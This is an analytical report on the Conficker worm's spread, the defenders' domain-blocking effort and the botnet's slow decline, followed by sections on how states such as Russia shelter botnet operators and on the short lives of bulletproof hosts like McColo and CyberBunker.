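Restarting a router removed the KV malware, but Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, kept infecting machines for years after its author seems to have abandoned it. Defenders logged its bots for most of that time, leaving a good record of what happens to infected computers when nobody commands them.

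### How many machines it reached

Conficker used a flaw that let one computer run code on another over a network, without anyone opening a file. Microsoft had published a fix four weeks before the worm appeared, but about 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009.

CAIDA's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* shows how fast the worm spread. CAIDA, a research group, monitors a large block of unused internet addresses, where most traffic comes from programs looking for victims. Before November 21, at most 3,222 addresses an hour probed for the service that Conficker attacked. On December 1, the number reached 145,586.

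A second version, released on December 29, also copied itself to USB sticks and guessed weak passwords on office networks. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the defenders' documents, lists infections aboard Royal Navy warships, on more than 800 computers in Sheffield's hospitals, and in the German armed forces.

Estimates of the worm's size in early 2009 range from a cautious minimum of 3 million computers to 15 million. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that one year after the worm's release, an estimated 5 to 13 million infected computers were behind about 6 million IP addresses. Unlike Torpig, Conficker may have had more computers than addresses, presumably because so many of the computers shared office connections. Over a longer period, addresses again outnumber computers, and the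 defenders' logs for 2009 contain 223 million different addresses.

### How defenders took control

The first version of Conficker generated 250 domain names each day and tried to fetch new instructions from them. Researchers soon worked out the formula and began buying the names.

In late January 2009 Microsoft asked the company that runs .biz to help block the worm's domain names. That company asked ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, to waive its registration fees, something ICANN had never done. By February 12, when Microsoft announced what became known as the Conficker Working Group, its members had registered every name the worm would use for the next ten days. The Chinese registry also joined, more readily than the group had expected.

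The author responded with a third version, Conficker C, which generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 country-code endings. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate before the new list took effect on April 1. Most agreed, although a few said their national laws forbade it and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Some of the generated names already had owners, including Southwest Airlines, which redirected its name before millions of bots could overload its website.

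The longer list also made it harder for the author to reach the bots. Bots running the earlier versions tried all 250 names, so the author could reach any bot online that day through a single name that defenders missed. A Conficker C bot tried only 500 of the 50,000. If it picked them at random, the author would reach 1 percent of the bots in a day with one name and would need about 230 names to reach 90 percent. Some members of the group suspected that the list was a decoy, meant to exhaust them while the author relied on the new version's peer-to-peer channel.

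The defenders are known to have failed twice to register a domain name, on March 10 and March 17, and more bots upgraded to Conficker C, which eventually reached nearly a million computers. In April the author used the peer-to-peer channel to install a spam program and a fake antivirus product on these computers. Close to a million people paid $50 to $100 for the fake product, and in 2011 police arrested several people connected with the fraud. The Rendon Group found no sign that the author had tried to use the botnet after that April, and nobody had publicly identified him.

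The Working Group saw keeping the botnet from its author as its greatest success, and its inability to clean the infected computers as its greatest failure. It couldn't order the bots to remove the worm, as police later did with Emotet, because the author had used encryption to stop anyone else who registered one of the worm's domain names from issuing commands.

### Six years of clean-up

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used the group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly the infections disappeared. They counted the IP addresses that appeared each hour, which limits repeat counting of machines whose addresses change, and divided each of 62 countries' counts by its number of broadband subscribers.

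In a typical country, infections grew until late 2010 and then declined by a nearly constant percentage each week. If *H* is the number at the peak, the number *t* weeks later is *He*^(−*γt*). The median *γ* was 0.009, a loss of 37 percent a year. The slowest countries lost about 23 percent a year and the fastest more than 50 percent. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

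Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had set up national programs that helped internet providers warn customers about infections. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries had cleaned up faster than others. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they measured more than half the time (*p* = 0.54). With so few countries running programs, the analysis could have missed a modest benefit.

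Participants in the German and Dutch programs said they had passed Conficker data to the providers. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers did warn their customers, but told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their machines. Both still had relatively few infections at the peak. Finland, which has had a notification system since 2005, also kept its infection rates low. Warnings may therefore work when providers keep sending them, but a national program doesn't guarantee that they will.

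Software piracy was a much better predictor of how heavily a country was infected. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy rates had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries with low rates. Many people with unlicensed copies of Windows turn off updates for fear that Microsoft will disable their software, so they miss security fixes.

### The half-life of an abandoned botnet

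Two later counts allow a rough check on the study's rate. The Working Group saw more than 7 million infected addresses on October 28, 2009, according to eWeek. In October 2015 DomainTools, an internet data company, reported that over 700,000 were still routinely trying to reach their control servers. A roughly tenfold drop in 5.9 years gives a half-life of about 21 months (5.9 years × ln 2 / ln 10). Counting addresses instead of machines distorts both figures, but much of the distortion cancels out if it was similar in the two years.

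But the botnet did not begin to shrink until about the end of 2010. If it still had 7 million addresses then, the half-life was about 17 months, close to the 18 months implied by the median rate that Asghari and colleagues found. The Working Group's own 2015 estimate, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*, was slightly lower, at over 600,000 addresses.

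More recent figures mostly count detections by security software rather than infected addresses. Dark Reading's *Conficker* reported in 2017 that Trend Micro's products were detecting the worm more than 20,000 times a month. Around 2020 a rival, Bitdefender, was recording up to 150,000 detections a month, according to *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*. The higher figure doesn't mean the worm was growing, because each company sees only its own customers' computers, and a detection may be an attack that the software blocked. HKCERT (2019), Hong Kong's computer emergency team, did count addresses, and found 565 with Conficker in the first three months of 2019, making it the third most common botnet family in the territory.

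### Why the decline was so slow

GameOver Zeus lost about 1.2 percent of its bots a day in the month after its takedown. Conficker's median loss rate works out to 0.13 percent a day, about a ninth of that. Most of the difference may come from reinfection, because Conficker could replace the machines it lost without its author's help.

When existing bots recruit new ones, a botnet of *N* bots changes by (*b* − *d*)*N* a day, where *b* is the number of new infections per bot per day and *d* is again the daily loss rate. A botnet can therefore shrink slowly even while owners are cleaning many machines. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. If the botnet had 5 to 13 million machines and was no longer growing much, owners must have been cleaning about 50,000 a day, or 0.4 to 1 percent of the total.

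The Rendon Group lists ways of infecting new machines for the first two versions of Conficker but none for the third, Conficker C. The number of addresses with Conficker C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, a loss of about 0.4 percent a day. The earlier versions, which were still spreading, held steady over the same year. The versions differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that whether a worm can spread affects its survival more than whether its owners neglect it.

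Reinfection was easy because removing the worm from a computer did not necessarily close the security hole it had used. People also brought the worm back by saving their files to a USB stick before cleaning the machine and plugging the stick in again afterward. The Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer security researchers, heard from organizations whose cleaned computers were infected again after a restart, and wrote a "vaccination" program to prevent this.

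Many owners never tried to clean their machines, because Conficker used so little bandwidth and computing power that an infected computer seemed to work normally. The worm also switched off Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites, which kept the usual automatic fixes from arriving.

The machines that stayed infected were increasingly ones that nobody maintained. In *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*, Lemos (2016) described the worm surviving on outdated versions of Windows. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so owners of infected computers were apparently less likely than other users to upgrade. Asghari and colleagues suggested that some of the infected machines might be forgotten embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) rather than PCs.

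Defenders lost interest as well. Jisc (2014), which runs the British academic network, stopped its own monitoring for Conficker because it produced only a handful of alerts a day.

Malware that cannot spread by itself may also last for years. The nonprofit Shadowserver sends network owners free reports of infections. Its *News & Insights* shows that it was still reporting VPNFilter every day in February 2022, almost four years after the FBI seized the malware's control domain.

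### Who can take over an orphaned botnet

In the autumn of 2009, Conficker was on millions of computers, but as far as anyone could tell, no one was giving it orders. The great majority of the bots ran one of the first two versions, and Conficker's author could not reach them. An infection can last for many years while being useless to its author.

A computer with an abandoned infection may still be useful to somebody else, because it probably lacks other security fixes too, and a new intruder can break in without touching the old malware. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker and GameOver Zeus logs from six weeks in late 2014 and found that 15 percent of the GameOver Zeus IP addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs. Because addresses get reassigned, this may overstate the overlap, but matching them day by day still gave 6 percent.

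Taking over the orphaned botnet itself is harder. The newcomer needs a channel the bots still check, such as a domain name that has become available, and the bots must accept the newcomer's commands. The researchers who took over Torpig in 2009 needed little more than the right domain names. Conficker's encryption made a takeover much harder, although several people told the Rendon Group that some experts and governments could probably manage it with considerable effort.

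If malware sends out stolen data without waiting for orders, whoever controls the destination may not need to command the malware. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) describes how the company's researchers used a sinkhole to investigate spyware called Wainscot. They found an Indian military computer near the Pakistani border that was still sending out data automatically.

Defenders can also lose a botnet they have captured. Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets of 2008, lost its control servers when McColo went offline. Its bots then fell back on generated domain names, which the security company FireEye registered before the operators could. FireEye stopped after about two weeks because registering the names cost too much. The operators then regained control of the bots, which still had the malware installed.

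The Working Group knew about Srizbi's return, and it avoided the same expense because it could register domains for free. But defenders have to hold the domain names while the botnet shrinks, and with a half-life of 18 months, a botnet of 7 million takes 15 years to shrink to 7,000. Asghari and colleagues urged national programs to help pay for sinkholes over the long term. By the time the Rendon Group finished its interviews, some country registries had already said they would stop blocking Conficker C's names.

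## Botnet operators and the states that shelter them

Conficker infections lasted for years with nobody in charge, but a botnet makes money only while someone runs it, and that person has to live somewhere, often with a family.

A botnet operator in Moscow is in less danger than one in Singapore, so operators need a haven more than their bots do.

### What happened to named operators

American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev in 2014 as an administrator of GameOver Zeus, and later offered $3 million for help catching him. Russian journalists looked for him at a luxury housing complex in Anapa, a Black Sea resort, where residents said he was lying low, according to The Moscow Times. IBTimes UK's *World's most wanted hacker Evgeniy Bogachev fuelled Kremlin's espionage efforts* later described him as living there openly, with a yacht and a collection of luxury cars. No police force is known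 to have arrested him.

In May 2025 German police named another Russian, Vitaly Kovalev, as "Stern", the leader of TrickBot and Conti, BleepingComputer reported. He had already been charged and sanctioned in 2023 along with other members of the group, but investigators then believed he was only a senior figure, according to SecurityWeek's *Alleged Conti, TrickBot Gang Leader Unmasked*. Rustam Gallyamov, Qakbot's alleged leader, was not in custody either when the US Department of Justice announced his indictment that month.

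Operators elsewhere have been less safe. Singapore arrested YunHe Wang, the alleged operator of 911 S5. In May 2025, Cyprus arrested Searzhudin Aktulaev, a Russian accused of infecting about 80,000 users of a freelancing website with TVRAT, which lets an intruder control a computer remotely. According to *Russian national facing 20 years for malware campaign that infected 80,000 freelancers* (Greig, 2026), the campaign ran from June 2016 to November 2017.

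Accounts differ on whether police arrested the two Ukrainians suspected of maintaining Emotet's infrastructure. The Record reported that they had, and that the men faced up to 12 years in prison. The Kyiv Post wrote that the authorities had identified the men but had not said whether they were in custody, only that "measures are being taken to detain them". In 2024, police were still looking for Emotet's leader, known as "Odd", according to SC Magazine.

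| Case | Where the person lived or was found | Outcome | Did the botnet return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus: Bogachev | Anapa, Russia | Charges in 2014, no known arrest | A smaller version within six weeks |
| TrickBot: Kovalev | Russia | Sanctions in 2023, German wanted notice in 2025, no known arrest | Yes, within weeks of the 2020 action |
| Qakbot: Gallyamov | Moscow | Indictment in 2025, no known arrest | On a small scale, in under four months |
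| Emotet: two suspected technicians | Ukraine | Identified in 2021, conflicting reports of arrest | Yes, after almost ten months |
| 911 S5: Wang | Singapore | Arrest in 2024, extradition case pending | Police closed its successor |
| TVRAT campaign: Aktulaev | Cyprus | Arrest in 2025, extradition to the United States in 2026 | No return reported; the campaign ended in 2017 |

All three men believed to be in Russia are free, but the sample is small and not random. Aktulaev is in the table because Cyprus arrested him. An operator who lives in Cyprus without attracting attention can't appear in it, so the table makes arrest outside Russia look more likely than it is. Conficker's author is also missing, because nobody has publicly identified him.

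Prosecutors also choose which names to publish. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that Bogachev's was one of the first they released under a new policy of naming suspects. Aktulaev's indictment, by contrast, dates from 2021 and was still sealed when he appeared in court in 2026. It makes sense to name a suspect who is unlikely to leave home, but to keep the charges secret if he might travel. Public lists of wanted hackers may therefore contain a disproportionate number of people whom the police don't expect to catch.

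A haven protects a botnet's operator, who may or may not rebuild after a takedown. In the table, whether a botnet recovered (last column) doesn't closely follow what happened to its operators (third column). Costin Raiu of the security company Kaspersky told The Record that physical action against Emotet's operators made that takedown different from "exclusively virtual" ones such as TrickBot's, but Emotet still came back with TrickBot's help. Qakbot's alleged leader stayed free, but the botnet never regained its former size.

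The cases do show that Russia can shelter an operator for years after he has been publicly identified. Until then, anonymity may be enough to protect him. Wang allegedly ran 911 S5 for eight years without the protection of such a state. A haven is most useful if an operator is identified, and he needs only an apartment, an internet connection and a government that leaves him alone, which is much less than a data center would need.

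### How safe harbor works

A safe-harbor state is one that doesn't arrest or extradite certain cybercriminals living there. Russia is the best-documented case. Its constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, so the United States can't have Bogachev extradited to Pittsburgh, where he was indicted, as long as he stays in Russia.

A country is a haven only if its government refuses to extradite suspects and also declines to try them, so Russia's ban on extraditing its citizens doesn't by itself make it one. Ukraine's constitution also protects its citizens from extradition, and Germany surrenders its own only to other EU countries and international courts, but both countries can prosecute the same people at home and often do.

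The protection in Ukraine doesn't cover foreigners. Police in Kyiv arrested Karen Vardanyan, an Armenian member of the Ryuk ransomware gang. Ukraine extradited him in July 2025, and an American court sentenced him to two years in prison, according to Greig's *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence* (2026).

Russian authorities tolerate cybercriminals on certain conditions, the best known being that they leave Russian targets alone. Hackers who do so expect free rein, according to Western experts cited in RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*. Ransomware gangs write similar limits into the rules for their affiliates, the partners who carry out attacks for a share of the ransom. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) found that gangs had long banned attacks on the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and since May 2024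 had also banned attacks on the BRICS countries, including China, India and Brazil.

Hosting companies face limits as well. Aeza, a Russian provider, had rented servers to cybercriminals and hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign. In April 2025 Russian police arrested its chief executive and a co-founder, accusing them of hosting an online drug market. Recorded Future thinks the authorities acted because Aeza had become involved in the drug trade inside Russia. Aeza's competitors quickly offered to take on its customers, so criminals lost one supplier but could still rent servers from others.

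The third condition is usefulness. Recorded Future's first *Dark Covenant* report described "spoken and unspoken agreements" between criminals and officials, mostly from law enforcement or the intelligence services. An official might give a hacker a task, take a bribe, or ignore him. If a hacker works for an intelligence service, foreign pressure may make the service hide him better, but an official who only takes bribes may abandon him once the case becomes embarrassing.

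### What the Conti chats reveal

The best evidence about these arrangements comes from Conti's internal chats. Someone leaked a large archive of them after Conti declared its full support for the Russian government on February 25, 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The chats show that Conti held job interviews, set coding tests and negotiated salaries, according to Rapid7 (2022).

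On April 9, 2021, two Conti members discussed the interest of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, in files about the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The files came from Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists. Rapid7 thought the exchange also indicated that the FSB was involved in some of Conti's funding. The Intercept (2022) concluded more cautiously from the chats that Conti was an independent criminal business that Russian intelligence had approached at least once.

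After the leak, Bellingcat's executive director, Christo Grozev, said his organization had received a warning that a cybercrime group acting on an FSB order had hacked one of its contributors. That fits the chat and gives some outside support for the approach, but it doesn't establish that the FSB paid Conti.

Other messages suggest that more than one agency made requests. Fokker and Tologonov (2022), who analyzed the leak for the security company Trellix, found that Conti sometimes took special requests from one of two "offices". They thought one was probably the FSB's St. Petersburg headquarters, whose address a manager mentioned. According to Recorded Future, a senior member called "Professor" gave the GRU a list to review. He also knew that his "paying" contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, wanted information about COVID-19. It isn't clear whether they were paying him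 for information or he was bribing them.

In July 2020, Conti also broke into Academi, an American private military company formerly called Blackwater. The Russian government apparently received some of the stolen files. Recorded Future could not tell whether an agency had ordered the break-in or the hackers had offered the files out of patriotism.

The criminals who wrote these messages had reasons to exaggerate their connections, and some were plainly joking. One manager told a colleague he would get a reward in the Kremlin if they had really encrypted an American bank. The chats are good evidence that senior members believed they had contacts in the security services and acted on that belief, but weaker evidence of how much control those services had.

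IBTimes UK reported that researchers found Bogachev's botnet had searched infected computers in Turkey and Ukraine for terms such as "top secret" and "arms delivery". A bank thief has little use for such documents, so the searches suggest that he was also collecting intelligence for someone, though they don't show for whom.

The chats also show the limits of a haven. The Intercept reported that one frequent poster appeared to be a Russian living in Australia and that another member was a 55-year-old Latvian woman. Moscow could do little to protect either of them from local police.

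### When Russia makes arrests

Russia sometimes arrests hackers who attack foreigners. In July 2021, after a series of attacks on American companies, President Biden told President Putin to act against ransomware gangs. The FSB later raided homes linked to REvil, one of the largest gangs, and said it had done so at the request of American authorities. Check Point Research reported 14 arrests in early 2022. Some observers took this as a sign of goodwill, but their hope faded after Russia invaded Ukraine.

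In June 2025 a Russian court convicted four of the REvil members of trafficking in payment card data and released them for time served. Recorded Future calls such outcomes lenient compared with what the men might have faced in the United States. The charge is a clearer sign of leniency than the sentence, because it concerned stolen cards and not the ransomware attacks that had prompted the raids. If the four had been in custody since the raids, they had served more than three years, longer than Vardanyan's American sentence. Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian member of the Conti conspiracy, received four years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026).

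Russian authorities acted again in October 2024, about a week after American and European authorities seized infrastructure and funds from Cryptex and two other money-laundering services. Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and seized $16 million in rubles. The services' alleged operator, Sergey Ivanov, was still in pretrial detention that December.

Recorded Future argues, based on who gets arrested, that since 2023 the Russian state has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them, sacrificing money launderers while protecting hackers who can supply intelligence. The speed of the Cryptex arrests suggests that investigators already had a file on the service and waited to use it until foreign pressure made that worthwhile. Conti and TrickBot members, by contrast, have mostly been detained only briefly. Russian media reported the arrest of the TrickBot member Fyodor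 Andreev in July 2024, two months after Germany put him on its wanted list. That September, a Conti member told a colleague that he was out of custody.

This theory explains the difference between Cryptex and Conti, but it would fit almost any event, because an arrest counts as control and the lack of one as protection. Bribery and rivalry between agencies, both of which Recorded Future acknowledges, could produce much the same pattern without a central policy. Conti's members thought the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic while the ordinary police sided with the Americans. Under any of these explanations, an operator's safety depends on particular officials, and he can't be sure how long they will protect him.

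### Travel in 2025 and 2026

An operator under Russian protection loses most of that protection when he leaves Russia. Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee, landed in Thailand on October 31, 2025, and Thai police arrested him in Phuket six days later on an American warrant. US prosecutors accuse him of hacking for a company that worked on behalf of the Russian government, and he denies the accusation. Investigators had traced him partly through a username and a Russian phone number that he used on several accounts.

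State connections don't always protect a hacker abroad. They didn't prevent Obrezko's extradition, although his case concerns espionage rather than a botnet. Bart van den Berg, a former Dutch government cybersecurity analyst, told RFE/RL that Obrezko had perhaps "overestimated his protection" from the Russian state.

The United States gained custody of three Russians accused of cybercrime between June and early September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). They were Obrezko, Aktulaev and Sergei Filimonov, whom Georgia extradited over an alleged scheme to steal from bank accounts. Confirmed losses were about $14.6 million, according to Warminsky's *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US* (2026). RFE/RL reports that such arrests had been less common since 2021. Three extraditions in one summer may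 mark a change, but Aktulaev had been arrested more than a year earlier, and extraditions can cluster by chance.

The state can also help a hacker after his arrest abroad. Swiss police detained Vladislav Klyushin, a businessman with Kremlin contracts, in 2021, and an American court sentenced him to nine years for trading on hacked company information. He went home in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. Roman Seleznev, a payment card thief whose father sat in the Russian parliament, left prison in the same exchange. Both men had money or connections that made Moscow want them back, so an ordinary programmer can't count on such help.

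### Whether naming and sanctions can replace arrest

Police who can't arrest an operator can still publish his name, freeze his assets and frighten his partners. In May 2025 German authorities publicly sought 18 suspected members of the TrickBot and Qakbot groups, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame 2.0*. The suspects could now be arrested if they travel abroad. Sanctions also forbid Americans to pay the people listed, which can make paying a ransom illegal.

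Investigators often find it easier to seize an operator's money than to arrest him. They seized cryptocurrency from Gallyamov even though Russia could refuse to hand him over.

Distrust also hampers these gangs. After a REvil member was arrested in November 2023, the Black Basta ransomware gang wiped the cryptocurrency wallets and data it had shared with him. Some gangs began asking new affiliates for deposits of about $5,000, partly because they feared swindlers and undercover police. Customers are at risk even if the operator is safe in Russia, since police traced some of SmokeLoader's buyers through its seized database.

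Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware gangs' income fell 35 percent, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. One gang, Hunters International, blamed publicity and complained that attacks on critical infrastructure earned nothing if the authorities did not authorize payment. But the fall can't be credited to naming alone, because two of the largest gangs collapsed in early 2024, LockBit after a police operation and ALPHV after its leaders apparently ran off with an affiliate's money.

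New gangs kept appearing despite the wanted posters. Recorded Future counted 34 new extortion websites from May to December 2024 and 60 from January to September 2025, an increase from about four a month to nearly seven. Many of the gangs were small or recycled other gangs' stolen data, so the count is a poor measure of total harm. Several men named in Operation Endgame kept their accounts on two leading criminal forums.

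Kovalev's case shows that naming someone is a weak punishment. He had already been under sanctions for two years when Germany identified him as TrickBot's leader. Alexander Leslie, an analyst at Recorded Future, told Wired that the identification "bridges gaps in our understanding of Trickbot", according to PYMNTS's *Hacking Ringleader ‘Stern’ Identified by Law Enforcement*. Investigators can use it to connect old cases and look for his associates, but it does not change Kovalev's own situation.

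Rewards run into the same obstacle, because someone still has to arrest a fugitive after a tip locates him. The United States is offering $11 million for a co-conspirator of Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian whom an American court sentenced to 70 months over the Nefilim and Hive ransomware (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator*).

Sanctions and publicity therefore seem to limit what an operator can earn, whom he can trust and where he can spend his money, without forcing him to stop. They may also tie him more closely to the officials who protect him, since he can no longer leave the country. One forum user predicted that hackers recruited by the Russian government would live in "a golden cage with a collar". If so, publicly naming a bank thief could make him more likely to obey when those officials ask him to spy.

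## Whether botnets outlast physical havens

Data centers that promised to protect criminals' equipment have rarely lasted as long as Russia's protection of operators such as Evgeniy Bogachev.

### HavenCo and its landlord

HavenCo opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime platform about seven miles off the English coast whose owner, Roy Bates, called it an independent country. The founders planned to rent out servers that no court could reach. They promised armed guards and server rooms filled with nitrogen, so that nobody could enter without breathing gear. They predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the third year.

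*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reports that the nitrogen was a myth. HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. After its cable provider went bankrupt, HavenCo depended on a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection. Denial-of-service attacks sometimes kept it offline for days.

Britain considered Sealand its own territory but never raided it. Instead, the Bates family took over HavenCo in November 2002. The company owed them large payments, and they worried that its customers would damage Sealand's reputation. Earlier that year, they had rejected a plan to stream films because they feared that the United States would press Britain to act. One founder, Ryan Lackey, said the family broke the takeover agreement within days and excluded him, which the family disputes. The company's website went offline in 2008.

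Ordinary hosting suited most customers better than HavenCo's servers on Sealand, which cost about ten times the mainland price. A gambling company had to register a business wherever it wanted to take payments, and it then usually rented servers there too. Keeping records on Sealand gave little legal protection, because a court could jail a company's executives until they handed the records over. The Tibetan government in exile, HavenCo's one publicly confirmed client, later used a hosting company in Arkansas.

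### Hosts cut off by their carriers

The Russian Business Network, a hosting company in St. Petersburg, charged phishers, spammers and identity thieves high prices for servers that stayed online. The Shadowserver Foundation's *AS40989 RBN AS RBusiness Network* (2008) describes a password-stealing program that used the same server there for about nine months, while other criminals regularly moved between providers. The company never acted on Shadowserver's complaints.

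In late 2007 the Italian-owned carrier Tiscali cut the company's main connection to the rest of the internet. A security researcher quoted in ASIS International's *Russian Cybercrooks Adopt Lower Profile* (2008) said that Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency had prompted Tiscali to act, and that an insider had warned the company two days before the cutoff. He said the company moved to a Chinese network, and then to servers in Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India and elsewhere, until the Russian authorities forced it to close. Another analyst said it closed because press coverage had made it too embarrassing for the government to tolerate.

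The anti-spam organization Spamhaus disputed the Chinese part of this account. Its *RBN as Chinese as Caviar & Borscht* (2007) reported that the new addresses were registered under Chinese names but used the same upstream network as before. By November 16, ten days after the company's main networks disappeared, only one of the new address ranges was visible, and it had no detectable web server. The company's customers moved faster, and many of their operations had reappeared elsewhere by November 9, according to Virus Bulletin's *Russian Business Network leaves Russia* (2007).

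McColo operated from California between 2004 and 2008, although Spamhaus believed the people running it were in Moscow. It was a haven only because nobody had acted on the complaints against it. On November 11, 2008, its two carriers disconnected it after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Six major botnets lost their control servers (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*).

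Spam fell immediately, but estimates of the drop ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* put it at about 60 percent and explained that companies would have missed much of the change if they counted only the mail that got past blocklists. Clayton's records from a British internet provider show that the effect was uneven. The provider rejected 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the shutdown, and about 50,000 a day afterward.

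On November 15 McColo briefly found another carrier. Its bots began sending spam again, then lost contact within hours when that carrier also disconnected McColo. This is unusually clear evidence that the bots depended on McColo, because the infected computers stayed the same and only the connection to their control servers changed.

*Spam Back to 80 Percent Pre-McColo* (Hines, 2008) cites Symantec figures showing that spam was back to 80 percent of its earlier level by December 23. Google saw a full recovery in the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown. It also said that spam had grown by an average of 1.2 percent a day that quarter, as Hines (2009) reports in *Google*. At that rate, spam would have been at roughly 40 to 50 percent of its old level at the start of January, well below Symantec's figure. The two companies saw different mail, and spam may have dipped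 over the holidays, so the speed of the early recovery is uncertain.

The customers who ran botnets found other hosts. Many of their control servers had been at Atrivo, another American host, before it shut down in October 2008, and several now moved to Russia. But some customers had to rebuild, and Spamhaus expected them to infect many new computers because old bots would keep trying to reach McColo's addresses. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found fewer spammers and reductions in 87 percent of the regions that sent spam. The total volume of spam had still recovered, so the remaining senders were presumably each sending more.

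### CyberBunker and Virtualine

CyberBunker rented out servers from a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands and later from another in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. According to *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), its customers included operators of several botnets and a marketplace that allegedly handled about 90 percent of Sweden's online drug trade.

To prove that the company knowingly helped criminals, German investigators asked it to host a website that looked like a lottery scam. In September 2019, 600 police officers took part in a raid on the bunker, timed for an evening when the staff were out at a celebration dinner. The police seized 403 servers. Data Center Dynamics' *German court convicts eight over illegal bulletproof data center* reports that a court later convicted eight people and sentenced the main defendant to five years and nine months in prison.

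*Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021) reports that prosecutors opened 227 cases against the bunker's customers but had to drop most of them because they couldn't identify the suspects. Some of the customers' bots also outlived the bunker and kept trying to contact servers that police had taken away. About nine months after the raid, the security researcher Karim Lalji examined traffic still arriving at the bunker's old addresses. He told The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 8.8.20* (2020) that he had found "a fair amount of residual botnet communication".

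In March 2026, Virtualine, a more recent host, advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who were the subject of an official police request. Virtualine would transfer their servers to a shell company with no visible connection to it and switch them back on. The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) quotes this offer, and also Virtualine's boast about how much abuse it had ignored.

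In October 2026 the FBI seized the web address where Virtualine advertised its services, but the Justice Department said Virtualine was still hosting a site it had built with a customer who sold sexual images of children.

| Host | Known period of operation | What ended it | What customers did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| HavenCo | 2000–2008, independent until late 2002 | Takeover by its landlord | Typically used ordinary hosts |
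| Russian Business Network | At least October 2006 to November 2007 | Loss of its main carrier, then Russian pressure | Moved many operations within days |
| McColo | 2004–2008 | Disconnection by its carriers | Moved control servers, several to Russia |
| CyberBunker | Until September 2019, in two bunkers | Police raid | Mostly unknown, since few were identified |
| Virtualine | Since at least September 2024 | Loss of its web address in October 2026, though some hosting continued | At least one stayed |

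A haven can supply space and power for years and still fail because it depends on outside carriers, which answer to other governments and to their own customers. Two of the five hosts failed this way, and HavenCo never had a reliable connection. A botnet's bots use thousands of separate connections, and no carrier can cut them all without disconnecting its own subscribers. But havens can hide their customers better than their buildings suggest. CyberBunker's customers stayed anonymous even after police had its servers.

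### Why recorded lifetimes favor botnets

The botnet Emotet lasted about nine years, including a ten-month absence, and Qakbot had been running for 16 when the FBI uninstalled it. McColo, an illicit host, lasted four years, so botnets outlast illicit hosts by years on these figures.

But botnets that fail quickly leave few records, because researchers have no time to name them and police have no reason to organize an operation against them. Suppose 100 botnets start every year, of which 90 last a month and ten last five years. Their average lifetime is about seven months. A researcher who counted every botnet running on a given day would find about 50 long-lived ones and seven or eight short-lived ones. Long-lived botnets would make up 87 percent of the sample, despite being 10 percent of those that start.

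Small haven hosts can also disappear unnoticed, but this probably distorts the record less than it does for botnets, because even a failed data center tends to leave behind a lease, a company registration and a carrier contract. HavenCo is well documented even though it had only about ten customers. The gap between the recorded lifetimes therefore probably overstates the advantage of botnets, and nobody can say by how much without knowing how many botnets failed early.

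### Whether botnets still depend on a few hosts

Botnets can replace paid havens for sending spam or relaying traffic, where any one machine is expendable. A hijacked laptop makes a poor control server, though, because a control server has to stay online at an address the bots can find. Grimmelmann argued in 2012 that botnets had made paid havens unnecessary for professional criminals, who could steal computers more cheaply than they could rent them, but criminals kept paying for hosting. CyberBunker hosted botnet control servers in 2019, and Virtualine was still advertising to spammers and phishers in 2024.

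Botnets still need such servers, but they probably don't depend on one or two companies for them. 911 S5, TrickBot and Emotet each had dozens or hundreds of servers, so losing one hosting company would probably not have shut down any of the three.

Botnets similarly depend on domain names. According to figures from Krebs on Security, the Popa botnet had thousands of devices for every domain that the FBI and its partners took down. Peer-to-peer botnets can avoid this weakness, but few of the botnets that Nadji and colleagues tested had a peer-to-peer backup.

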